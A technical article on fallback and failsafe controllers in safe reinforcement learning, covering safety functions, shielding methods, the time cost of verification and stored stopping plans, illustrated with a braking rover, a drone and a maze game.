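# Fallback and backup controllers in safe reinforcement learning under time constraints

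## Safe action sets and replacement actions

In safe reinforcement learning, a fallback controller supplies an action when no safety check has approved the learning program's choice in time. Machines such as drones, cars and robot arms cannot pause while software works out whether the next move is safe. A car, for example, keeps moving during the calculation. The motors need a command at every step, so a fallback command must already exist in case the check is late. The subject draws on machine learning for the learning program and on control engineering for the emergency manoeuvres and the proofs that they work.

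### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, through trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state (for a vehicle, its position, its speed and nearby objects) and picks an action. The action changes the state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The rule that picks an action in each state is the agent's policy, often a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines as the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The states, the actions, the rule giving the probability of each next state, the rewards and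 the discount factor together form a Markov decision process.

At the start, the agent has no information about which actions yield high reward, so it has to try some. A common method, ε-greedy exploration, picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action that has looked best so far. García and Fernández observe that most exploration methods ignore risk, and that random choices can lead the agent into states where it damages itself or its surroundings. This is harmless in a video game but not on hardware, where a penalty for crashing helps only so far because the agent has to crash to receive it. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even when the agent is not exploring, and acts on its best current knowledge, it may still choose an unsafe action. In their simulated parcel delivery, an unprotected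 drone learned to keep clear of a second drone after many safety violations in training.

In a simple example, a small rover drives at 2 m/s towards an obstacle, can brake at up to 4 m/s², and chooses a new acceleration every 0.1 s. Each safety computation must finish within this 0.1 s control period. At full braking, the rover needs 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 m and 0.5 s, or five control periods, to stop. If it holds its speed, it covers 0.2 m per period. An exploring agent will eventually try accelerating when the rover is 0.5 m from the obstacle, and after that even full braking cannot prevent a collision.

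### The safety function

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 47 works that use proofs to restrict an agent to safe actions, and fitted them into one framework. The framework centres on a safety function φ(s, a), which returns 1 if a verification procedure has shown action a to be safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. A 0 can therefore mean that the action is dangerous, that it is harmless but the procedure could not prove it safe, or that the procedure had not finished checking it by the deadline.

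The verified safe action set, A_φ(s) = {a : φ(s, a) = 1}, contains all actions that pass verification in state s. It is a subset of the truly safe actions and may be much smaller. Leaving out safe actions reduces performance. By definition, the framework never includes an unsafe action, which would void the safety guarantee.

Checking for a collision within the next control period is not enough. If the rover is 0.6 m from the obstacle and holds its speed of 2 m/s for one period, it ends up 0.4 m away without a collision, but it now needs 0.5 m to stop. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, analyse the same situation with a car driving straight at a wall. They use the term inevitable collision states for states in which the car has not hit the wall but is going too fast to stop in time. At a distance of d metres, the highest speed from which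 the rover can still stop is √(8d) m/s, which gives 2 m/s at 0.5 m.

Krasowski and colleagues address this by making φ account for future steps. An action passes only if every state it can lead to satisfies the safety specification and has a non-empty verified safe action set. Safety then follows by induction. If the agent starts in a state with a verified action and executes only verified actions, each state it reaches is safe and offers another verified action, until the episode (a single training run or mission) ends and no further action is needed. Without the second condition, the agent can run out of verified actions after one step, as happens to the rover that holds its speed at 0.6 m.

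Verifying one action requires knowing that verified actions exist afterwards, and a known manoeuvre keeps this definition from being circular. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, counts an action as safe if a given fallback controller still works from every state the action could produce. The rover's manoeuvre is full braking. An acceleration a, held for one period, carries the rover 0.2 + 0.005a metres forward and leaves it at a speed of 2 + 0.1a, from which it needs (2 + 0.1a)²/8 metres to stop. The action passes if the sum of these distances does not exceed d. Holding speed (a = 0) passes when d is at least 0.7 m, and full braking passes when d is at least 0.5 m. At 0.6 m, the verified set consists of all braking rates from about 1.9 to 4 m/s².

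### Reachable sets and invariant sets

Those figures assume level ground and perfect brakes. Suppose that slopes can add or subtract up to 0.5 m/s². A rover that tries to hold its speed for one period will then travel between 0.1975 and 0.2025 m and end at a speed between 1.95 and 2.05 m/s. These possible outcomes form a reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in at a later time, given any disturbance the model allows. A proof of safety has to hold for the worst state in the set. Here, that state belongs to a rover that has gone furthest and fastest and has only 3.5 m/s² of braking left on a downhill stretch. This worst case raises the distance needed for holding speed from 0.70 m to about 0.80 m. A rover 0.75 m away on level ground could safely carry on, but φ returns 0 because the model allows for a slope. For more complicated machines, the exact reachable set is usually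 impractical to compute, so the software computes a larger set certain to contain it, which adds further caution.

Proving that the system stays safe beyond the next period requires an invariant set, which is a set of states that a known controller can keep the system inside indefinitely. For the rover, the simplest invariant set is all the positions where it stands still, clear of the obstacle. The brakes keep it there, and it stays safe if nothing drives into it, which is a common condition. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often settle for "passive" or "legal" safety, under which an unavoidable collision that someone else causes does not count against the agent.

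Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) note in *The Safety Filter* that finding some invariant set is rarely hard, since a robot that never moves is safe but useless. It is harder to find a set large enough to work in. On level ground, the rover can use a much larger set, which contains every combination of distance and speed with v² ≤ 8d. Full braking keeps the rover inside this set until it stops, and since the rover cannot brake any harder, no larger set would be safe for an obstacle straight ahead. The set is also the recoverable region of full braking, meaning the states from which that fallback can still keep the rover safe. Machines that cannot stop need a different safe state to end in, and Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of an aeroplane flying a holding circle and a spacecraft on a safe orbit. They also warn that a set of rest states can be so thin that the slightest disturbance pushes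 the system out of it. A rover parked on a slope, for example, stays at rest only if its brakes hold.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a set as *control-invariant* if control signals exist that can keep the system inside it, and as *forward-invariant* if a particular controller does keep the system inside it. A fallback controller needs a forward-invariant set, because a safe action is little help if it has not been computed by the deadline.

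### What happens to an action that fails

Action replacement, the scheme closest to the idea of a fallback, uses a replacement function ψ(s) that returns a verified action for the current state. The rule is:

- if φ(s, a) = 1, execute the agent's action a;
- otherwise, execute ψ(s).

The intervention rate is the share of steps in which a safety mechanism changes the agent's action. Krasowski and colleagues compare replacement with two alternatives, action projection and action masking. Projection finds the verified action closest to the one the agent proposed, while masking restricts the agent to verified actions before it chooses. If the rover is again at 0.6 m and the agent proposes holding its speed, projection brakes at about 1.9 m/s², the mildest rate that passes verification. This brings the rover to the edge of its recoverable region, where full braking is the only option left in the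 next period. Masking would have removed the option of holding speed before the agent chose. Replacement may use any rate in the verified set, including the full 4 m/s². Wang and colleagues describe the trade-off between projection and replacement from a control perspective. A filter that switches to its fallback only at the boundary of the safe set restricts the agent least in principle, but it can make the machine jerk back and forth if the agent keeps proposing actions that would cross that boundary. Using the closest safe action gives a smoother correction.

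Krasowski and colleagues found two general designs for ψ in the literature. One draws an action at random, with equal probability, from the verified safe action set. The other calls a failsafe controller, whose action is safe by construction. Random sampling requires the safe action set to be computed first. This takes one quadratic equation for a rover with one control input, but it can take longer than the control period for a machine with many joints among moving people. Krasowski and colleagues call the failsafe controller "the only feasible option" when the situation is complex, time is short and building the set online takes too long.

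The claim is a little too strong as stated. The survey itself describes a 2021 method by Shao and colleagues that never builds the whole set. It samples a few new actions near the rejected one, tests each with φ, and executes the closest that passes. Each test takes time, and if they all fail, this method also falls back on a failsafe action. A weaker claim still holds, which is that the agent can try other replacements while time remains, but its last resort has to be an action that needs no search.

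The survey adds that the failsafe action "could also stem from human feedback", which is hard to reconcile with its own definitions. They require ψ(s) to belong to the verified safe action set, and a person's reaction belongs to that set only if it has been verified. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026), a study of drone flight, has the same difficulty. It uses the same kind of safety function but allows the replacement to be either provably safe or "simply a well behaved one". If the replacement is only well behaved, the induction argument holds only until the first intervention, however rigorous φ is.

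### Hard guarantees, probabilistic guarantees and none

A hard guarantee means that no disturbance the model allows can cause a violation, either during training or afterwards. The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to cover all safety-relevant behavior of the real system, and the sensors to report the state correctly within known error bounds. Koenighofer and colleagues note that if the model wrongly marks a dangerous state as harmless, the shield (their name for the mechanism that blocks unsafe actions) will not keep the agent out of it. Guarantees rule out only a specified kind of failure under stated conditions, which is how Hsu and colleagues answer the common objection that engineers who speak of guarantees are promising absolute safety. For example, the rover's safety proof for a dry floor does not apply on ice.

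Probabilistic guarantees allow a small chance of failure even when the model is right, and their strength depends heavily on the period that chance covers. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) defines safe actions as those that keep the next state inside a set with probability at least 1 − ε, which covers only one step. The rover takes 36,000 steps an hour, so with ε at one in a million, adding the per-step probabilities bounds the hourly chance of leaving the set at 3.6%. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses the same kind of sum, a union bound, to extend its per-step tolerances to the whole run. Hobbs and colleagues report that commercial aviation reserves "extremely improbable" for about one event in a billion flight hours. To reach that figure by the same sum, the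 rover would need an ε below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

A shield that checks a probabilistic limit one action at a time can still let an agent break it, as Koenighofer and colleagues show with a toy problem. The specification limits the chance of reaching a bad state within four steps to 0.1, and an agent meets the limit if it takes a certain risky action at most once. A shield that permits any action after which the limit is still attainable will permit the risky action at every step, since each time the agent could behave safely from then on. An agent that takes it every time therefore breaks the limit, even though the shield permitted each action. Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for a car on a public road, where the rare events that a statistical assessment misses may be the ones that matter.

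Many methods do not guarantee safety. Some include safety in the reward in the hope that training produces a careful policy. Others use a neural network to estimate danger. Hsu and colleagues accept that this is useful in practice but stress that the resulting filter has no guarantees.

### Fallback, backup, failsafe

A controller's name in this literature does not indicate what kind of guarantee it has. The "fallback safety controller" of *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* satisfies a formal definition of safety, whereas the "fallback controller" of *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) may be a human expert. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) assumes a "backup policy" that is certain to be safe from a given set of states; the backup policy in the Gaussian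 process paper is safe only with high probability. A "recovery policy" is often learned from data, but the one in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) provably keeps the system inside an invariant set, such as the states in which a flying robot is at rest on the ground. In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), "fail-safe" supervision implies abandoning the task and bringing the vehicle to a minimal-risk condition.

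Here, a *fallback controller* is any controller that supplies the action when the agent's own action is not verified in time, whether or not it has a safety proof. A *failsafe controller* is a fallback controller with a proof, under stated assumptions, that it brings the system to a safe state and keeps it there. The term *backup policy* appears where the original papers use it, with a note on whether a proof exists. A *recovery policy* is a fallback controller learned from data, usually without such a proof.

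## How long safety checks take and what runs when time is up

A safety mechanism can test the one action the agent proposes, search for a single safe alternative, or compute the whole verified safe action set. These tasks take very different amounts of time. Suppose the rover's control period is 100 ms and its computer needs 5 ms to test one action. Testing the agent's own action leaves 95 ms. If that action fails and the program has 50 alternatives to try, testing them all takes 250 ms, during which the rover covers half a metre at 2 m/s. A robot arm with six joints and ten torque levels per joint has 10⁶ candidate actions, so computing its full safe set at 5 ms per action would take 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. Eight processor cores working in parallel could test the 50 alternatives in 35 ms, but would still need more than ten minutes to test the million.

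Action replacement needs only one verified alternative, so it can stop checking once it finds one. Masking cannot stop early. For an agent with a finite list of actions, Krasowski and colleagues describe masking as a loop that runs the safety function on every action in the current state. They add that if the mask can verify only one or a few actions, the agent has nothing to explore and cannot learn properly. Projection also returns a single action, but it must find the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed, which is harder than finding just any safe action.

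### Why the cost grows

The 5 ms in the example is arbitrary. The real figure depends on the verification method, and the methods slow down for different reasons.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability lays a grid over the state space and works backwards from the unsafe states, marking the points from which the worst disturbance could force the system into them. It can handle unsafe regions of any shape, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, the rover's distance and speed give 10,000 grid points, while a drone with three position and three velocity coordinates has 10¹². Krasowski and colleagues consider the method infeasible beyond four variables. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* that every unsafe region also needs its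 own backward computation. A designer can do this in advance for a fixed wall, but not for a pedestrian who steps into the road.

The computation needed also grows rapidly when safety rules are written in temporal logic, which expresses rules about sequences of events, such as "after a warning, stay out of the corridor until it clears". Software translates the rule into an automaton, a device with a finite number of states that records how close events have come to a violation, and combines it with a model of the surroundings. Two robots on a floor of 100 tiles have 10,000 joint positions, and five robots have ten billion. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the computation needed to build the automaton in advance grows exponentially with the number of discrete states. Checking an action during operation takes less computation, which grows linearly with the number of states but exponentially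 with the length of the rule.

Computing safety checks in advance still leaves some work at run time. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) observe in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* that a shield computed for every combination of state and action fills a huge database, and that looking up an entry can cause significant delays.

Set-based reachability analysis describes a reachable set with a few numbers instead of a grid. A common choice is the zonotope, which is defined by a centre c and a list of vectors called generators, the columns of a matrix G. It contains every point c + Gξ for which each entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1. For example, two perpendicular generators in the plane span a rectangle. If a linear model x′ = Ax + Bu + w describes the motion, where u is the action and w the disturbance, the software finds the next reachable set by multiplying the centre and generators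 by A, shifting the result by Bu, and appending generators for the disturbance. For a drone with six state variables, each generator takes 36 multiplications. If the disturbance adds six generators per step, the set has 60 generators after ten steps, and the last step takes about 2,000 multiplications, a negligible load for a laptop. Krasowski and colleagues describe the computational complexity as polynomial in the number of state variables for most set representations. However, the method handles only shapes that the chosen representation can express.

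Comparing two such sets can take longer than computing them. In their benchmark, Krasowski and colleagues computed an invariant set in advance and stored it as a list of flat faces, Cs ≤ q, with one row of C per face. An action passes if the next reachable set, a zonotope with centre c and generators G, lies entirely inside the invariant set. Checking this takes one short matrix calculation, Cc + |CG|**1** ≤ q, where **1** is a vector of ones, so that the second term adds up how far the zonotope extends towards each face. Obtaining the list of faces is harder, because a zonotope with 60 generators in six dimensions can have nearly 11 million of them. The survey describes the conversion as too computationally demanding for systems of higher dimension. Propagating the set takes polynomial time, but a complete safety check may include other operations that scale much worse.

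Projection adds an optimisation problem to the reachability analysis. Kochdumper and colleagues compute one reachable set for all available actions at once, in a form that preserves the link between each action and the states it leads to. Wherever this set overlaps an obstacle, some of the actions are ruled out, and the solver looks for the closest action that remains. To miss an obstacle, the system has to stay beyond at least one of its sides. The problem is slow to solve because the solver has to choose a side for every time interval in which an overlap occurs, using a variable for each side that is either 0 or 1. These variables make the problem a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers and others need not be. A four-sided obstacle that overlaps the set in ten intervals gives 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. Good solvers discard most of these without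 examining them one by one, but a designer cannot count on that at every step.

Kochdumper and colleagues offer several ways to save time. Replacing the curved reachable sets with zonotopes that enclose them makes the constraints linear and the program significantly faster to solve. The linear program's solutions are still safe, but it rejects some actions that the exact version would accept. The shield can therefore test the agent's proposed action against the exact constraints first, and use the linear version only if that test fails. Merging similar constraints from neighbouring time intervals reduces the number of 0-or-1 variables, and replacing the safe region with its largest convex part makes them unnecessary.

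Another way to save time is to compute reachable sets beforehand for small blocks of the state space. The number of blocks grows exponentially with the dimension, as with a grid, but symmetry can greatly reduce it. A car responds to its steering in the same way whatever its position and heading, so the blocks don't have to divide up those variables. In the benchmarks, a small racing car needed five precomputed sets, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane needed 256, and a quadrotor flying in three dimensions, with ten state variables, needed only one.

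Many speed-ups lower the average time but not the worst-case time. Krasowski and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Cheng and colleagues that projects actions with a control barrier function, a function whose value separates safe states from possibly unsafe ones. A neural network guesses the correction before the optimiser starts. The corrected action is often already safe, so no optimisation is needed. If the guess is wrong, the program still has to solve the full problem, so the control period must be long enough for that case or the controller needs something else to execute.

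### Online shielding on the way to the next decision

Some agents do not decide at every step. A service robot that has entered a corridor has nothing to choose until it reaches the other end, so its computer can use the time in between for safety checks. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) built a shield on this idea and tested it on a two-player version of Snake. Each player steers a growing snake through a maze and tries to finish eating the apples of its own colour before the opponent finishes theirs. A snake can turn only at crossings, so the crossings are the decision states.

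The computation starts as soon as the agent's snake enters a corridor. The next crossing is already fixed, but the other snake could be in several places by then, so the program builds a small Markov decision process. This model contains every route the other snake could take in the meantime, with the probability of each, and extends a fixed number of turns (the horizon) beyond the agent's arrival at the crossing. For each corridor the agent could enter next, a probabilistic model checker, software that computes exact probabilities in such models, finds the lowest achievable probability of a collision within the horizon. When the agent reaches the crossing, the shield blocks the corridors that are too risky.

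Whether a corridor is too risky depends on how it compares with the safest one available. A corridor with collision probability p stays open if δp is no greater than the lowest collision probability among all the corridors, where δ is a setting between 0 and 1. The shield allows up to twice the minimum risk when δ = 0.5 and only the minimum when δ = 1. At least one corridor always stays open, which prevents the agent from getting stuck, but even the safest corridor may still be dangerous. The safety function φ, by contrast, can return 0 for every action.

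Könighofer and colleagues timed 200 shield computations for horizons from 10 to 29 turns and snakes of length 10 and 15. Up to a horizon of 17, the slowest computation took less than a second. At 20, the mean was still under a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. Close to 30, the mean exceeded ten seconds and the slowest took minutes. The time grows exponentially with the horizon, by at least 40% per additional turn judging by the slowest computations at 17 and 20.

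The length of the snakes made little difference to the measured times, even though the theoretical bound on the number of states grows quickly with length. That bound is proportional to h · lᵃ · lᵉ, where h is the horizon, l the length of the snakes, and a and e the numbers of crossings that the agent and its opponent can reach. With two crossings each, going from length 10 to length 15 multiplies the bound by about five. The bound therefore evidently overstates the work for mazes like this one.

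The paper cites an earlier shield for a similar game. Computing that shield entirely in advance took about six hours for a horizon of only ten. The online version is much faster because it analyses only the crossings that the snake approaches.

In the tests of the agent's play, the horizon was 15 turns. An agent that trained with the shield and kept it afterwards won 96 of 100 games, against 54 for an agent that trained without one. The shielded agent lost no training games through collisions. These results strongly support looking 15 turns ahead, but win rates don't measure whether the safety checks finish on time. The timing measurements show that if every corridor takes one second to cross, a horizon of 20 meets the deadline on average but misses it in the slowest cases.

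Könighofer and colleagues give no worst-case computation time, and they recommend the method only where the agent has an alternative, such as "waiting", if the analysis is not finished. They also advise that the average time between decisions should exceed the average analysis time, which is sensible but too weak for a machine that must meet every deadline.

Their implementation partly reduces the problem. When the opponent commits to a corridor, the program can recompute the shield without that uncertainty, reusing much of the earlier calculation. If the update is late, the earlier result is still available. A corridor with zero collision probability in the first analysis remains safe over the horizon of that analysis whatever the opponent does, provided the model includes all the opponent's possible moves.

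Waiting suits a robot standing at a junction, but the moving rover would have to brake to a standstill, which is itself a failsafe manoeuvre. The rover also has to make a decision in every control period. Könighofer and colleagues say online shielding is unlikely to work when every state is a decision state, because there is almost no time between decisions and the model to be analysed becomes enormous. Low-level control of drones, cars and robot arms generally falls into this category.

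### The rule at the deadline

An action that the program has not verified in time must count as unsafe. The definition of the safety function implies this, but a programmer can easily get it wrong. The software must reject the agent's action by default and accept it only when the proof is complete. If it instead lets the action through unless the check rejects it, a slow check has the same effect as a pass. Suppose the rover is 0.5 m from the obstacle, the agent proposes to accelerate, and the check takes 120 ms instead of the usual 5 ms. Software that allows actions by default sends the command to the motors at 100 ms, and the rejection arrives 20 ms later, when full braking can no longer prevent the collision.

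An unfinished check of an action does not show that the action is safe. If a rover takes five control periods to stop and the program has ruled out a collision only in the first three, the action has not passed, because the rover could still collide in the last two. If time runs out during a search over many actions, the program may still execute any action that has already passed its own check.

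The program also has to predict the rover's state at the deadline, with an allowance for disturbances, and verify the action from there. The rover travels 20 cm during 100 ms of computation, so a proof that starts from its position at the beginning of the calculation does not show that an action taking effect at the end is safe. Könighofer's shield similarly analyses the next crossing before the snake arrives.

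### An optimiser with a time limit

In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) use two programs in sequence. They test mainly on a simulated robot that steers towards a target without a map, using distance readings from a laser scanner. The safety rules are logical formulas over real numbers. One forbids a right turn if any reading falls below a threshold calculated from the robot's shape and largest step, and another limits how far the robot may drive towards anything the scanner detects.

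At each step, the shield tests the agent's action against the rules. If the action violates one, an optimiser has a fixed time to find the permitted action closest to it. If it finds nothing in that time, a simpler solver supplies any action that satisfies the rules, even one far from the agent's original action.

In tests, a fully trained agent reached its target in 90% of runs with the simpler solver alone and in 92% with the optimiser. For an agent whose scanner data the researchers had deliberately cut off, the rates were 47% and 69%. Choosing the closest action therefore helps the agent reach its target, especially when the shield intervenes often. Collision rates were the same with either program. The trained agent had no collisions, and the agent without scanner data collided in about 1% of runs, which Kim and colleagues attribute to obstacles that fall between the scanner's beams.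 Since the choice of program made no difference to safety in these tests, it makes sense to give the optimiser a time limit and switch to the simpler solver when it runs over.

The published algorithm sets a time limit for the optimiser but none for the simpler solver that backs it up. The shield's main guarantee, which Kim and colleagues prove before deployment, is that the rules are *realizable*, meaning that for every possible sensor reading and every recorded history, at least one action satisfies all of them. This guarantee does not limit how long the solver takes to find such an action.

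This check is valuable because the robot also has a rule against repeating an action in the same place, meant to stop it going round in circles, and this rule can leave it with no permitted action. In one configuration with a long memory and a coarse division of the actions, the solver found no permitted action at some point in 336 of 500 test episodes. Another configuration completed all 500 episodes without this problem, but the proof procedure showed that it could also run out of actions.

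Realizability ensures that a safe action exists, but not that a solver will find it within 100 ms. The rules use arithmetic with products of real numbers. A decision procedure for this arithmetic always terminates, but termination alone does not guarantee an answer in time. In the simulation, a slow answer does no harm because the robot moves only after the shield returns an action, but a physical robot would keep rolling while the solver ran.

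In their comparison of shielding techniques, Kim and colleagues list their own method as not working in real time, and they describe the time needed to find a safe alternative as an open problem. The only technique they list as working in real time is a set of if-then conditions, but it can return only a default action, which may not exist in every situation. For a robot with a safe default, such as braking in time, the obvious arrangement is to set a time limit on each of the two programs and use the default as the final fallback after both. The final fallback must have a known execution time.

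### Sampling nearby actions, then failing safe

The 2021 method of Shao and colleagues tries random actions near the rejected one before it resorts to a failsafe action. The designer chooses the number of samples, so the search has a known maximum time as long as each test does. With 5 ms per test and a 100 ms period, the rover's computer could test the agent's action and 18 samples, leaving 5 ms to send the command.

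Whether 18 samples are enough depends on how much of the neighbourhood is safe, and in particular on the number of action dimensions. Suppose half of the sampled range is safe in each dimension, independently of the others. With one dimension, as for the rover, all 18 samples fail about once in 260,000 searches. With six dimensions, only one sample in 64 is safe, and the search fails about 75% of the time. The robot would then use the failsafe action in most interventions, even though many safe actions are available. Kochdumper and colleagues also criticise sampling for often finding no feasible solution when the action space has many dimensions, and they present their mixed-integer projection as the remedy. Their solver finds the closest safe action, but its running time is much harder to predict. For a machine with a strict deadline, a search that finishes on time but often fails may be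 preferable to one that nearly always succeeds but is occasionally late, provided the failsafe action is good.

There are less random ways to choose candidates. The early shield by Alshiekh and colleagues (2018), which Krasowski and colleagues also cover, lets the agent submit a ranked list of actions and executes the highest-ranked one that passes. This uses the agent's own preferences and needs no measure of distance, which may not exist for discrete actions such as "turn left" and "pick up". Selim and colleagues (2022) instead correct the rejected action in small steps, pushing its reachable set away from the obstacle. Kochdumper and colleagues object that each correction requires computing a new reachable set, which is computationally demanding. Under a deadline, the number of corrections would also need a cap.

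In all these schemes, the failsafe action must be ready before the search begins. One way to do this is to store a complete failsafe plan that was verified during an earlier control period.

### A drone in a narrowing canyon

The 2026 study *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* applied zonotopes to a real small quadrotor, the Crazyflie 2.1. The quadrotor flew between walls that gradually closed in, and air from its propellers bounced off the walls and pushed it around. A learning program proposed the thrust and tilt angles, and a ground computer with an ordinary laptop processor tested each proposal using position data from a motion-capture system.

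The test checks that no state the drone could reach with the proposed action touches an obstacle, and that the drone could return from every such state to its current one. The second condition is meant to ensure that the drone always has a way out, since it starts in a safe state and can always return to the previous one. If the action fails the test, the drone switches to a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller that multiplies the deviation from the target by fixed gains.

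Both sets depend on how large a disturbance the model allows. Fixed worst-case bounds make the first set larger and the second smaller, which makes the test harder to pass. The researchers therefore estimated the bounds during the flight. After each step, the program calculates the disturbance by subtracting the predicted state from the measured one. A regression model, trained continuously on recent states, actions and disturbances, predicts the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the disturbance over the next few steps. The reachability analysis then assumes that the disturbance stays between μ − 3σ and μ + 3σ.

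The researchers made five flights with these adaptive bounds and five with fixed ones. They divided the canyon into cells two centimetres wide and calculated the share of proposed actions that passed in each cell the drone visited. The average over the cells was 24.99% with fixed bounds and 63.1% with adaptive bounds. The regulator flew long unbroken stretches of the narrow part with fixed bounds but stepped in only occasionally with adaptive ones. This matters for training because the learning program skips its update whenever the regulator acts. The figures don't translate directly into intervention rates because they are averages over places rather than over time, but a difference this large probably reflects a real effect.

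The paper gives less evidence on timing. It presents zonotopes as the efficient choice that makes real-time operation possible, but gives no computation time for them. In the paper, 25 time steps last half a second, so one step lasts 20 ms, which would leave room for four tests at the rover's 5 ms per test. The flights are decent evidence that one test per step is practical on a laptop processor for a model with six state variables. It is unknown how long the slowest test took or what the drone would have done if a test had overrun.

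The safety guarantee depends on the three-standard-deviation bounds. If the disturbance follows a normal distribution and the predictions of μ and σ are exactly right, a given component lies outside the bounds in 0.27% of steps. At 50 steps per second, this happens every seven or eight seconds on average. The drone received a new target position at most every ten seconds, so a disturbance component would typically exceed the bounds at least once between targets. One such step does not mean a crash, because the margins add up over several steps and a single excess may cancel out. But the proof does not cover the flight at that moment, and real gusts tend to cluster, which is worse than the calculation assumes. The researchers exclude a person suddenly pushing the drone, and note that wind with a different distribution would need different bounds. The percentages therefore measure how much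 freedom the agent gains when the model assumes less about the air, and part of that gain comes from accepting a risk that the fixed bounds were meant to exclude.

Computing the regulator's action takes one small matrix multiplication, so the action is ready at every step, however long the reachability analysis takes. But the researchers designed the regulator for a linear model of the drone without disturbances. With fixed bounds, it controlled the drone most of the time at the narrow end of the canyon, where the disturbances were strongest. It worked in these flights, but the study does not prove that it keeps the drone off the walls.

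## Preparing a failsafe manoeuvre before each deadline

A robot can have a proven safe fallback ready in time if its computer verifies a complete stopping manoeuvre in advance and stores it in memory. If a later check misses its deadline, the robot carries out the stored manoeuvre.

The stored plan starts with one intended step, an action of the agent's choice held for one control period, and ends with a full stop. Each control period then runs as follows:

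1. The robot executes the intended step of the stored plan.
2. Meanwhile, the computer predicts the robot's state at the end of the period and builds a new plan from there, made up of the agent's next action and another full stop.
3. The computer checks the whole new plan for collisions, up to the standstill.
4. If the plan passes before the period ends, it replaces the stored plan and the loop starts again.
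5. If the plan fails, or the check is still running, the robot begins the stopping part of the stored plan.

During the stop, the computer goes on checking new plans, and the robot returns to its task as soon as one passes.

For the rover at 2 m/s, a plan to hold its speed for one period and then brake takes 0.7 m. Suppose the first plan starts 1.0 m from the obstacle:

| Distance at the start of the plan | After the intended step | After the full stop | Result |
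|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.8 m | 0.3 m | passes |
| 0.8 m | 0.6 m | 0.1 m | passes |
| 0.6 m | 0.4 m | collision (0.1 m too little room) | fails |

The computer checks each plan one period before it starts, so it rejects the third plan while the rover is driving from 0.8 m to 0.6 m. At 0.6 m, the rover carries out the braking part of the second plan and stops 0.1 m from the obstacle. It does the same if the third check hangs. If the second check hangs, the rover brakes from 0.8 m under the first plan and stops 0.3 m from the obstacle. A slow check can make the rover stop earlier than necessary, but it cannot cause a collision.

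Suppose a rover without a stored plan starts to look for a safe action when it is 0.6 m from the obstacle. If the search overruns by 0.3 s, the rover covers the whole 0.6 m and hits the obstacle at full speed. Even an overrun of 0.1 s is too long. A rule to brake at every missed deadline would help only with prior proof that braking from that point would be enough, which the stored plan provides.

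The rover does not always have to brake to a stop. After braking for three periods from 0.6 m away, it is 0.18 m from the obstacle and moving at 0.8 m/s. Holding that speed for one period and then stopping takes 0.16 m, so the new plan passes and the rover can release its brakes for that period.

### The proof and its assumptions

Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018) use this scheme for automated cars in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*. They argue by induction that, at the start of every period, the computer has a verified plan for bringing the car from its current state to a safe standstill.

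The claim is true at the beginning if the robot starts at rest in a safe place, because its plan can be to stay there. Suppose the claim is true at the start of some period. During that period, the robot executes the next part of its verified plan and cannot collide. If a new plan has passed by the end of the period, it starts from the state the robot has just reached, and the claim holds for the new plan. If no new plan has passed, the rest of the old one still leads to a standstill, so the claim holds for that. A robot that has already stopped stays where it is. The claim is therefore true at the start of the next period, and of every period after that for as long as the robot runs.

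This argument holds however long a check takes, because the robot needs a completed check only to continue with its task and can stop without one.

The check compares two sets for each period of the plan. Let Rⱼ be all the space the robot could occupy during the j-th period, and Oⱼ all the space obstacles could occupy during that period. If the stop takes F periods, the plan passes when Rⱼ and Oⱼ are disjoint for every j from 1 to F + 1. The rover's stop takes five periods, so its computer makes six comparisons per plan.

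The proof holds only if the system starts in a state from which a failsafe manoeuvre exists. A rover switched on while moving at 2 m/s, 0.4 m from a wall, has no such manoeuvre to store, and the algorithm cannot create one.

The method also requires a model that covers everything the robot and the obstacles might do, with a bound on every disturbance. If the model allows for slopes of up to 0.5 m/s², the plan that starts at 0.8 m narrowly fails, and the rover brakes one period sooner. If the ground is actually level, the rover stops 0.3 m from the obstacle. If the slope is steeper than the model allows, the stored plan may end in a collision.

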